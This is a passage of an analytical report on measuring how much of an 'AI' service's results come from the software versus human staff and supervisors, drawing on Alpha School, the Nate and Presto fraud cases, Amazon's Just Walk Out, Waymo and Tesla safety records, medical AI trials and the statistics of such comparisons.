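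The most serious gap is that nobody outside the school knows where its pupils started. Jacobs reports Unbound's claim that they grew 2.8 times as fast as the national average on MAP Growth. That figure and 10% proficiency could both be true, because a sixth-grader who arrives three years behind can grow twice as fast as expected and still fail a sixth-grade test. A few very large ratios could also have produced the 2.8. The pupils' autumn scores would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

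Alpha answers the selection argument by pointing to its campus in Brownsville, Texas, where the fee was only $10,000. According to the review, the first pupils arrived more than a year behind national standards and passed the national average within nine months, improving at about twice the normal rate. If those figures are right, they are good evidence that the model doesn't depend on very rich families. However, Alpha opened the campus at the request of someone at the rocket company SpaceX, for the company's employees and other local people, so the families may still have been unusual. The pupils also had the rest of Alpha's school as well as its software, so we can't tell from their results how much the software contributed.

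### Which claim does this evidence bear on?

Alpha's founders describe software as only part of what the school offers. In Alpha School's *Academic Talk* (2025), the co-founder and principal Joe Liemandt says, "Ten percent technology. Ninety percent motivation." Those shares aren't literal, but they don't fit the label "teacherless". Price likewise says that AI frees time for human connection. A school is entitled to sell technology and human support as one package, and parents who choose Alpha get both.

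The claim that matters to that parent is that the whole service works, and the evidence is best for this claim. Piper thinks the advertised numbers are close to meaningless, but that pupils who suit the programme probably gain more than they would at a conventional school. This seems a fair reading of the 2024–25 report. It is still unknown how much of the extra growth those pupils would have achieved at another expensive school.

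The evidence that the AI adds anything to the effect of the guides and prizes is much weaker. The closest comparison is with the school's own earlier years. From about 2017 to 2020, Alpha had small groups and short bursts of intensive teaching, but no learning platform. Chris Locke, who runs its high school, told the 2025 reviewer that pupils from that period were "fine" academically, and that each new group was a little stronger after the platform arrived. The software may well have caused the improvement, but Liemandt was also putting money into the school, and one employee's recollection is much weaker evidence than test scores.

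Piper tried the apps and suspects that they aren't what makes Alpha work. Christodoulou (2026), in *The great Alpha debate*, is more favourable to at least one of them, a mathematics program based on research into learning. But she doubts that a school can rely on software to teach the content while adults who needn't know the subject provide the encouragement. If she is right, guides who could also teach might achieve more, and the remote coaches may matter more than Alpha's publicity suggests.

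The home pilot and Unbound are the closest evidence on whether the AI would work alone. Neither supports a promise of 2x, though they don't show that the software is useless either. A better-run online school, or a home version that kept children interested, might do considerably better.

More than 2,600 public-school pupils in Texas and South Carolina now use the platform, according to company documents that Arshad cites. Because their schools have their own staff and can't remove pupils who struggle, the results could eventually show what the software adds to an ordinary school, if someone compares them with results from similar schools that don't use it. Houston is trying the platform in two schools. The district's superintendent says pupils there spent more time on the apps than planned, at the expense of other activities, so even a good result would partly reflect the extra hours.

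## How can outsiders learn how much work the staff do?

Parents who visit Alpha School can at least see the guides. In other services, the staff may work on another continent, and the customer sees only a completed order or a correct receipt. Most evidence about these staff's work has come from regulators, prosecutors and journalists who obtained internal information.

### An app that bought things by hand

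Nate was a New York start-up that promised its app could buy products from any online shop with a single tap. AI was supposed to choose the right size, fill in the address and card details, and confirm the order. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that Nate was "able to transact online without human intervention".

The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleges in its *Complaint* (2025) that contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere placed nearly all the early orders by hand. In February 2020 an investor asked Saniger how often "a human needs to get involved". He gave a success rate of 93% to 97% for "the automation piece only". In June 2021, the month Nate finished raising another $34 million, an employee told him that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

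The investor had also made a test purchase in the app, and it went through, but a purchase looks the same to the customer whether software or a worker in Manila fills in the form. According to the SEC, Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a list of investors' email addresses so that staff could complete the investors' orders promptly.

A better test would have been to place orders from addresses that Nate didn't recognise, and time them. Saniger had told one investor that an order took 10 seconds on average, while the SEC says manual orders took substantially longer. Slow orders would have been a good reason to ask for the logs, though they wouldn't have proved that people were placing the orders. Nate had a dashboard that showed its automation rate. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial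 Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025) that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard and called the data a trade secret.

Nate added simple bots in late 2021, but they worked only on websites it had trained them to use. The company closed in January 2023, after a news report raised doubts about its AI, and investors lost almost everything. Prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud in April 2025. He pleaded not guilty, and the allegations remain unproven. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, in *The First Real Test*, calls this the first case about AI disclosures to head for trial instead of a settlement. The criminal court scheduled a status conference for 5 November 2026.

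### Whose intervention counts?

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, which takes orders at drive-through restaurants. In five official filings between October 2022 and May 2023, the company claimed that the product eliminated human order taking. It also told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%.

According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2025), the first version of Presto's own software turned the customer's speech into text and displayed it to workers in places such as the Philippines and India, who entered every order. A later version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed a worker to enter about 70% of orders. The 95% of orders counted as free of intervention included orders typed by workers abroad, because the figure took into account only interventions by the restaurant's staff.

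That rate is useful to a restaurant manager, who wants to know how often the cashier will have to take over, but an investor needs to know how many more workers Presto must hire for each new restaurant. Presto had evidence that the whole service worked, and presented it as evidence that the AI worked alone. One executive warned colleagues in January 2023 that "AI is doing NONE of the work".

Presto corrected its claims only after learning that the SEC was investigating. In November 2023 it disclosed that over 70% of orders needed a worker. In December it explained that this figure applied only to the few restaurants testing the later version, and that most of the others needed a worker for every order. Even by Presto's narrow definition, the average non-intervention rate was 85%.

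Presto used another company's AI at its largest customer, and the SEC found that it hadn't made this clear either. In January 2025, the SEC ended the case by ordering Presto to stop such violations, but didn't fine it. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### The dispute over Amazon's shops

Amazon's Just Walk Out system lets shoppers take what they want and leave without queuing. Cameras and sensors track what each person picks up, and Amazon charges them afterwards. In April 2024 a claim went viral that the system relied on more than 1,000 people in India watching videos.

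The claim came from a May 2023 story in The Information, a technology news site. Its reporter Theo Wayt explains in *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* that the story made a narrower claim. It reported that in mid-2022 a team of over 1,000 people in India labelled images and videos to train the system and also double-checked some transactions. Amazon disputed the number of people but acknowledged both kinds of work.

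According to the same story, as quoted by Retail Insight Network, the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in May 2022, against an internal target of 20 to 50. Amazon disputed these numbers too. Even if they are right, people could have reviewed fewer than 70% of sales, because one sale might need several reviews. If each reviewed sale needed three, for instance, people looked at only about 23% of sales.

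Amazon responded in 2024 that its staff label data and "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts". This leaves open whether they check receipts afterwards. Jon Jenkins, a company vice-president, said in Axios' *Amazon pushes back on perception of Just Walk Out* (2024) that a team of "way less than 1,000" people helped to make sure receipts were accurate in "a small percentage of cases".

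Jenkins and The Information could both be right, because their claims are about two years apart and the system may have improved. A rate of 20 to 50 reviews per 1,000 sales would fit his "small percentage". But neither he nor Amazon's statement gave the actual rate, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had met its target.

Amazon was removing the system from its larger grocery shops at the time, and Retail Insight Network concludes that the human work had made the system too hard to expand. Amazon gave other reasons. One of the system's inventors told Fortune (2024) that its cost rises with the shop's floor area, while the cost of smart shopping carts rises with the number of shoppers. Amazon also said people doing a big weekly shop liked to see a running total.

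These reasons are plausible, but reviewers may also have been expensive. Amazon has since decided to close its own Go and Fresh shops, but by 2026 Just Walk Out was in more than 360 locations run by other companies. That growth makes it hard to call the technology a failure, though it doesn't show how much checking people still do.

### When pretending is a research method

Secretly having a person do the machine's work can be legitimate. In a "Wizard of Oz" study, participants use what seems to be a working system while a hidden experimenter produces some or all of its responses. Designers can then learn what people would ask the system for before building it.

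John Kelley's *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Office Information Applications* (1984) gives an early example. Kelley was developing a calendar program that would understand typed English. A hidden experimenter first stood in for the program, and Kelley used the participants' requests to build its vocabulary. The experimenter then helped less and less. In the final test, the program worked alone and responded correctly to between 86% and 97% of requests, depending on how strictly Kelley scored its responses.

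This range resembles the one Saniger gave his investor, but Kelley measured this one after removing the human. Researchers in such a study may deceive participants for an hour, but they normally tell them the truth afterwards. Anyone who relies on the results knows which responses came from a person. Nate could have shown investors the same demonstration as a test of whether shoppers wanted a one-tap checkout, if it had told the investors who was placing the orders.

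### Why 95% of cases may be less than half of the work

The most common measure of automation is the share of cases that the AI handles without a person. This share can be misleading because it gives quick and slow cases equal weight, and it also depends on who counts as a person.

Suppose a homework helpline gets 1,000 questions a day. Staff can answer 950 of them in a minute each, but the other 50 take half an hour each. The helpline then gives the easy questions to an AI:

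| | Staff minutes on 950 easy questions | Staff minutes on 50 hard questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff answer everything | 950 | 1,500 | 2,450 |
| AI answers the easy questions | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| AI answers them and staff spend 30 seconds checking each answer | 475 | 1,500 | 1,975 |

In both of the lower rows, the AI answers 95% of the questions, yet people still do 61% of the original work without the checks and 81% with them. There are 19 easy questions for every hard one, so even without checks, people do more than half of the original work whenever a hard question takes more than 19 times as long as an easy one.

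The number of corrections per hundred cases is a poor measure of how much work staff do, because checking takes time even if it changes nothing. In the LearnLM trial, tutors approved about three-quarters of the AI's messages with little or no change, but they had to read all of them. The correction rate also depends on the staff's habits. Lefevre, a later chief executive of Presto, argues in Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes* that workers stepped in too often, which made the AI look less capable than it was. He had an interest in saying so, but he may well be right. Tired staff who approve everything without careful checking, on the other hand, will have a very low correction rate.

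Staff minutes per case measure labour more closely, provided that they include time not spent on individual cases. Counting only the time spent on individual cases would have left out Nate's engineers on standby during a demonstration that went smoothly. Counting only the time people spent marking exercises would have left out the lab-in-charges in Uttar Pradesh, whose work was getting pupils to practise at all.

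Cost per case is easier for a buyer to find out, but it depends on wages and equipment as well as on how much work people do. If an order takes three minutes of someone's time, the labour costs $1 at $20 an hour and 20 cents at $4 an hour. A company that moves the work abroad can cut its labour cost by 80% without automating anything. A low price may also mean that investors are covering the company's losses.

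The staff-to-user ratio has a similar weakness, because companies choose whom to count. Alpha's figure of one guide for every five pupils leaves out the remote coaches. A company can also count everyone it employs or only those on shift, and the same choice arises with remote assistants for driverless cars. Outsiders can learn almost nothing about how much help each sale needed from a headcount without a number of users, like the 1,000 people in India.

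The best single figure is probably total paid staff hours, including checking and standby time, divided by the number of cases. It is harder to manipulate than other figures because payroll records can confirm it. But it can't show how the service would perform without the staff, since a few seconds of human work may prevent an expensive mistake.

### Who did the research?

AI companies face the same problem when they describe their own research. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Both can be true because an engineer can direct a change without typing any of it.

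The 88% is the share of changes that people contributed to, which may differ from their share of the work. A change would count whether the engineer wrote one sentence of instructions or spent two days rewriting the AI's code, and the other 12% of changes may have been mostly small. To estimate how much labour the AI saved, outsiders would need to know how many hours the engineers worked and roughly how long the same changes would have taken them without it.

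OpenAI's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents independently complete 46% of research tasks that last two to four hours. This figure isn't comparable to DeepMind's 12%, which is based on whether a person took part, because people may take part in changes that an agent could have finished alone. OpenAI's agents also failed 75% of complex coding tasks in one area, so the average depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

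In science too, the tasks that AI doesn't speed up limit how much time it can save. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps less in the laboratory. If experiments take up most of a project, AI could do nearly all the reading and writing and still save only a modest part of the total time.

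In mathematics, people want to know who had the ideas. On 2 December 2026 Google DeepMind posted two number theory papers. One proves a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of objects called class groups. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*, a team of AI agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano did the work using an internal version of Gemini 4. A computer checked the main theorems.

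The computer check establishes that those theorems are correct, but it can't show where the ideas came from. "Guidance" might mean that a mathematician only chose the problem, or that he suggested the central strategy or noticed that the agents had spent a week on a dead end. These possibilities would lead to very different forecasts of what the agents could do with a less expert guide, or with none.

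A record of each contribution would help. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, recommends "human-AI interaction cards" for this, along with a standard scale for how autonomously the AI worked. For a proof like this one, a useful record would list who chose the problem, proposed the strategy, found each key step and spotted the errors. It would also include the messages between the mathematician and the agents, so that readers could judge a vague entry such as "discussion" for themselves.

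Counting the entries would be as misleading as comparing the amounts of brick and mortar in Lewontin's example. Pagano might have supplied one step in 200, which the agents might never have found or might have found an hour later. With the record, someone could at least identify that step and run the agents again without it. The record should also include failed attempts, because a mathematician who picks the one promising approach out of 50 has contributed even if the agents wrote every line.

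### What a developer should report

Most of the confusion in these cases would have been avoidable if the companies had published a few more facts:

- Everyone who works on a case, whoever employs them and wherever they are. Presto's 95% left out the workers who typed the orders.
- The share of ordinary customers' cases that no person touched, taken from the logs. Nate's demonstrations and investors' orders got special treatment.
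- The version, sites and dates that each figure covers. Presto's 70% applied only to a few test restaurants, and the figures in the Amazon dispute were two years apart.
- Separate totals for handling live cases, checking finished ones and labelling data for training. The viral story about Amazon's shops ran these together.
- Total staff hours next to the number of cases, including time on standby. DeepMind's 88% counts a one-line instruction and a two-day rewrite as the same.
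- The rule that tells staff when to step in, published with the correction rate. Without it, nobody can check Lefevre's argument that Presto's workers intervened too often.
- For research, who supplied each important step, with the messages to back it up. "Guided by a mathematician" is too vague to show what the agents behind the Cohen–Lenstra proof could do alone.

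## Is a good safety record due to the AI or to the people supervising it?

Suppose a counselling service lets a chatbot answer the public while staff watch the conversations and correct it. After 10,000 conversations, the staff have made 200 corrections and nobody has come to harm. Based on this record, the owner proposes to dismiss the staff.

Most of the corrections may have been trivial, such as rewording a clumsy sentence. But if one in ten stopped a harm, the chatbot alone would have caused about 20 (200 ÷ 10). The record of zero harms fits very different answers:

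| Share of corrections that stopped a harm | Harms expected from the chatbot alone |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 |
| 1 in 10 | 20 |
| 1 in 2 | 100 |

To narrow this down, the service could ask independent experts what the uncorrected replies would probably have led to. If they judged 50 randomly chosen corrections and thought that 5 had stopped a harm, the plausible share would be about 3% to 22%, or 7 to 44 harms. Even that estimate is rough, because some users would have ignored bad advice, and an early correction may have kept a conversation from getting much worse.

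### How much can zero harms prove?

A clean record is limited evidence even about the supervised service. If every conversation has the same small chance *p* of causing harm, the chance of no harm in *n* conversations is about e^(−np), which falls to about 5% when *np* is 3. This gives the "rule of three", which puts the 95% upper bound on the rate at about 3/*n* after *n* cases without an event. For the counselling service, that bound is 3 harms per 10,000 conversations.

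The bound of 3 harms per 10,000 conversations applies only to the chatbot and the staff together, because together they handled all 10,000 conversations. The chatbot alone could cause 20 harms per 10,000, nearly seven times the bound, and still be consistent with this record. More supervised conversations wouldn't limit how much harm the chatbot could cause alone. After a million of them without harm, the bound would be 3 per million, but the chatbot alone might still have caused 2,000 harms.

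The rule also assumes that the conversations are independent and that someone would notice any harm. If a user acts on bad advice after closing the chat, the resulting harm may never appear in the record.

### Waymo's crashes

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and has the largest public safety record of any such service. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, using police records and adjusting for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. By this comparison, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death (about 3, where average human drivers would have had about 58).

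Three of the cities had no serious crashes at all, which makes it possible to apply the rule of three:

| City | Miles without a driver | Upper bound on serious crashes per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |

Atlanta's count of zero is too little evidence to show that Waymo beats human drivers there, Austin's is borderline, and Los Angeles's is convincing. A short test can also establish little. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that companies must test ordinary cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then 50,000 without one before applying to launch a service. If the driverless half passed with no injuries, the same arithmetic would still give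 an upper bound of 60 injury crashes per million miles, about 16 times Waymo's human benchmark. The rule does at least require testing without a safety driver, which no number of supervised miles can replace.

### What do the remote staff do?

When one of Waymo's driverless cars meets something ambiguous, it sends a request to a remote human agent, who might confirm what a camera shows or suggest a path around an obstacle. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 vehicles giving over 400,000 rides a week. That comes to 11,760 staff hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for requests.

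Averages like this can't show how much the help matters. Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to say (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). Waymo called the figure a trade secret.

The companies argue that the number is irrelevant. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, says a truck must stay safe even if nobody answers its request, for instance by pulling off the freeway (Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo told the senator that its car keeps driving while it waits for an answer, can reject the advice, and resolves most requests itself before an agent answers. It also said that agents don't help avoid collisions in real time.

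A remote worker who takes seconds to respond can't brake for a child running into the road, so Waymo's lower crash rate is probably due mostly to the car. Waymo's crash record is therefore much better evidence about the AI than the LearnLM trial, in which tutors approved every message before pupils saw it.

Agents can still prevent a crash by steering a car away from a dangerous situation before it develops. They also do safety work that doesn't change the crash rate, such as calling for help after a crash. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents.

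### Estimating the crashes that a driver prevented

When a safety driver is in the car, it is harder to tell who deserves the credit, because the driver can prevent a crash at the last second. Companies use simulation to estimate what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. They start with the recorded position and speed of everything near the car at the moment of the takeover, then run the scene forward with the software still in control. A model predicts how other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians would have reacted.

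*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's self-driving cars drove around Phoenix with trained drivers at the wheel, plus 65,000 miles without them. It reports 47 collisions or minor contacts. Of these, 18 happened on the road and 29 happened in simulations of what the software would have done if a driver hadn't taken over. If the simulations were right, counting only the real contacts would miss more than 60% of those the software would have had without drivers taking over.

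The software has changed completely since then, so the count is weak evidence about today's cars. The method is still the most direct one available for a supervised vehicle, but the modelled reactions are an obvious weakness. If the simulated cyclist swerves a little more skilfully than a real one would, the count misses a collision. The company also owns the simulator. Now that Waymo has hundreds of millions of driverless miles, it could check whether its simulated crash rates matched the actual rates after the drivers were removed.

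### Tesla with and without a supervisor

Tesla sells a driving system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which requires the driver to watch the road constantly. The company advertises about nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers have. That figure covers the software and an attentive driver together, and the driver must have prevented some of the collisions. Tesla's taxi service in Austin began in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, so its early record also reflects both the software and human supervision.

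Tesla has since removed the employee from some cars. In July 2026 it reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). If "notable" means any crash with a reported injury, the upper bound on the injury-crash rate is 7.9 per million miles, more than twice Waymo's human benchmark of 3.25 for Austin. Average human drivers would have about a 29% chance of covering the same distance without an injury crash. The record is therefore consistent with a very safe car or one somewhat worse than an ordinary driver. Including the miles driven with an employee on board would make the total look more impressive, but those miles tested a different system.

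"Unsupervised" cars can also get human help. Tesla told Markey that its remote operators can, as a last resort, drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour. A crash during such a manoeuvre may be the operator's fault. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, says Tesla has reported at least one crash to the federal road safety regulator that counts as a remote operator collision. A pseudonymous blogger, Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, finds five interventions by remote operators in the regulator's latest data and questions whether the service is as autonomous as Tesla claims. The five interventions are hard to interpret because Tesla won't release figures on how often operators step in when nothing goes wrong.

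### A chatbot for depression

In medicine, a system's benefit and its safety can depend on people to different degrees. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot the researchers had built. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use it for four weeks or join a waiting list. Among those with depression, users' symptoms fell by about half on average, and users improved by roughly 0.85 to 0.90 standard deviations more than people on the waiting list.

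Trained staff read Therabot's messages after it had sent them. They contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice.

Those 28 contacts probably explain little of the average improvement, since 106 people used Therabot and most talked to it for hours. Knowing that professionals were watching may have encouraged some participants, and a waiting list is a weak comparison because almost any regular activity might help more than waiting. But the trial is reasonable evidence that most of the helpful conversation came from the chatbot rather than the staff.

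If one contact in ten prevented serious harm, an unmonitored Therabot would have had about three serious cases among its 106 users. Even if no user came to serious harm in the trial, the rule of three would only put the rate with monitoring below about 2.8%, or 1 in 35. A company that released a similar app without monitors could fairly cite the trial for the improvement in symptoms, but it would have almost no evidence on what happens when a user mentions suicide and nobody is monitoring. A public app would also attract people in more acute distress than a trial usually admits.

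### A tool that doctors could ignore

In Penda Health's Kenyan clinics, an AI tool checked clinicians' work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of the tool, AI Consult, which Penda developed with OpenAI's models. It read the clinician's notes during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for a possible serious mistake, but the clinician made every decision.

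In a study of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, clinicians were randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

This result depended on Penda's work with its clinicians as well as on the software. Early on, clinicians often left red alerts unresolved, so Penda had colleagues promote the tool, tracked how each clinician responded to alerts and coached those who ignored them. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell from about 35–40% to 20% in the group with the tool. It stayed at around 40% in the other group, where the software generated alerts but didn't show them to clinicians.

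A clinic that installed the same tool without the coaching might therefore get much less than a 16% reduction. The study doesn't show how much less, because every clinician with the tool also got the coaching. It also doesn't show whether the coaching alone would have reduced errors, perhaps by making clinicians more careful with their notes.

The researchers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. But a trained clinician saw each alert first and could dismiss a bad suggestion before it affected the patient. The finding is therefore useful to other clinics with similar staff, but it is weak evidence that an app giving the same advice directly to patients would be safe.

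### When supervisors make things worse

The counselling example assumed corrections could only help. But supervisors also approve things they should have stopped, and sometimes overrule an AI that was right.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its stop signs out. The car sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. One of them answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, which is illegal in Texas. This account comes from NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt, so the incident doesn't count as a crash in Waymo's comparison.

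Markey's report suggests that the agent may have lacked an American driving licence or seen an outdated picture. The first explanation seems unlikely, since the agent was in Michigan and Waymo's staff with foreign licences are in the Philippines. The report is right that the case weakens Waymo's assurance that a car can reject bad advice, because a car that asks whether the signals are active when it can't tell has little basis for rejecting the answer.

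We still can't conclude that the car would have behaved perfectly alone. It had stopped correctly, but it might have moved off by itself a few seconds later. Waymo had already issued a recall in December 2025 over its cars passing school buses. Human drivers did poorly too, since five other vehicles passed the same bus.

Supervisors can also come to trust an AI too much. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those physicians averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the others, even though all 44 had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to check its answers. In practice, doctors might soon grow suspicious of an AI that made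 errors in half of their cases. Over-trust may be more dangerous when errors are rare, because doctors would then get months of good advice before the first error.

If staff become less alert when a model improves, the service can become less safe overall. Suppose a chatbot makes 200 harmful mistakes in 10,000 conversations and staff catch 95% of them, so 10 get through. A new version makes only 50 in the same number of conversations, but the staff have relaxed and catch 70%, so 15 get through.

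Supervisors' skills can also fade. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after it. The study wasn't randomised, and the patients or the workload may have changed. But if the doctors did lose some skill, a safety record from the first months of AI use would reflect supervisors who had trained without AI, and a hospital can't count on having such people in ten years.

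### Isn't supervision part of the product?

A company can reply that nobody uses the AI without its supervisors, so the joint record is the one that matters. Miller (2026) makes a version of this argument for driverless cars. He objects to the "gotcha" reaction after Waymo told the Senate that some of its remote staff are in the Philippines, and thinks people should treat the partnership between humans and cars as normal. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, draws a different conclusion from the same facts. "It is not autonomous driving," he says in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. He thinks companies would earn more trust by being open about the people behind the scenes.

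The reply is sound when the staffing is fixed and disclosed. Airline passengers don't ask how safe the autopilot would be without pilots, because every flight has them. Similarly, someone taking a Waymo across Los Angeles next week gets a car with remote staff on call, much like the cars in the record, so the combined safety figure for car and staff is the right one to look at. Markey's office says he plans a bill that would set standards for remote operators' location, qualifications and response delays, and require companies to report on them (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey). Such reports would help outsiders tell whether the cars still have the same supervision.

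It fails when a company provides less human supervision for each conversation or car. If the counselling service kept its staff but had them read only a random half of the conversations, its expected harms would rise from none to about 10 per 10,000, assuming that one correction in ten stops a harm. The brand, the chatbot and the phrase "human oversight" would stay the same. Waymo's 70 agents in February amounted to one for every 43 vehicles. By late November its fleet had grown to 4,488, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which would mean one agent for every 64 vehicles if there were still 70. Waymo may well have hired more, and it says that its cars need help less often per mile, but outsiders can't check either point without numbers that it withholds.

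A sudden rise in requests can overwhelm the staff even if the average ratio hasn't changed. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent staff a request to confirm, and many did so at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a backlog of requests delayed replies and added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of "operational management" and not of the cars' software.

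These requests aren't independent, so the rule of three underestimates the risk. Years of quiet days, when one car at a time needed help, couldn't show what would happen when hundreds needed it at once. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. That should shorten the queue in the next power cut, but it also means that humans will check less of what the cars do.

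Harder cases can also make the comparison misleading. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, where the company began offering rides to the public in California in November 2025. On 11 November 2026, the state barred its driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". Sataua reports that three cars had driven into an active construction closure and another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. The state had restricted the freeway service in May after similar incidents, and Waymo had changed its cars before resuming it.

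*Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes one recall for cars entering closed freeway lanes and another for cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Neither fault contradicts the 95% reduction in serious crashes on city streets. A passenger deciding whether to ride on the freeway would need a separate freeway record showing the miles driven, the crashes and near misses, and how often someone in a remote centre had to help.

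## Which experiments can separate the two contributions?

Where a record of supervised use is not enough, an experiment can separate the AI's contribution from the staff's by changing one at random and keeping the other the same. The invented education authority uses the most informative design, which varies both at random and so also shows whether the effect of one depends on the other.

*Isolating the "Tech" from EdTech* (Ma, Fairlie and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in El Salvador that came close to this design. Pupils in grades 3 to 6 were in one of four groups: extra Khan Academy lessons with a teacher, extra Khan Academy lessons with a supervisor who wasn't a teacher, extra lessons from a teacher without the software, or no extra lessons. Pupils learned more mathematics from the Khan Academy lessons than from the teachers' traditional lessons. But pupils and teachers were often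 absent and the teachers were poorly prepared, so the software may only have been better than rather weak teaching.

Pupils in an AI-only group may also rarely open the program, as happened in Uttar Pradesh, and then their scores are weak evidence of how well the AI teaches. The design's main flaw, though, is that it needs so many people.

### How many people would it take?

If scores are measured in standard deviations, a single score has a variance of 1 and the average of *n* scores has a variance of 1/*n*. With *N* people split into four equal groups, each group's average has a variance of 4/*N*.

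The main effect of the AI is the difference between everyone who has it and everyone who doesn't. Each side has *N*/2 people:

variance of the main effect = 2/*N* + 2/*N* = 4/*N*

The interaction adds and subtracts all four group averages, so all four variances count in full:

variance of the interaction = 4 × 4/*N* = 16/*N*

The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical size of the random error in the estimate. By the usual 5% standard of significance, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is 2.8 times its standard error. For an effect of size *d*, this gives:

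*N* = 2.8² × 4/*d*² for a main effect, and *N* = 2.8² × 16/*d*² for an interaction

| Size of effect | People needed for a main effect | People needed for an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 3,100 | 12,500 |
| 0.05 SD | 12,500 | 50,000 |

An interaction could easily be half the size of the main effect, and a trial would then need 16 times as many people to detect it as to detect the main effect.

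These numbers hold only if pupils' scores are independent, but pupils in one class share a teacher. If researchers randomly assign whole classes, they must multiply the numbers by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of pupils in a class and *r* is the share of the variation that lies between classes. Ma and colleagues assumed an *r* of 0.10 when planning their own trial. This doubles the number needed with their 11 pupils per class, and multiplies it by 3.4 with 25. A test at the start of the year reduces the number needed, because researchers can then adjust for existing differences. Ma and colleagues expected such information to explain 40% of the variation in final scores, which would cut the number by roughly 40%.

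Real four-group trials are often much smaller. In *Comparison of the Effects of Coaching and Receipt of App Recommendations*, Mohr, Schueller and colleagues (2019) studied 301 people with depression or anxiety who used a set of mental health apps for eight weeks. They randomly assigned each person to have a human coach or not, and separately to get automated app recommendations or not. By the formulas above, 301 people are enough to detect a main effect of about 0.32 SD or an interaction of about 0.65 SD, but few interactions are that large. According to *Human Support in App-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapies for Emotional Disorders*, people with a coach downloaded more apps but didn't use them more consistently.

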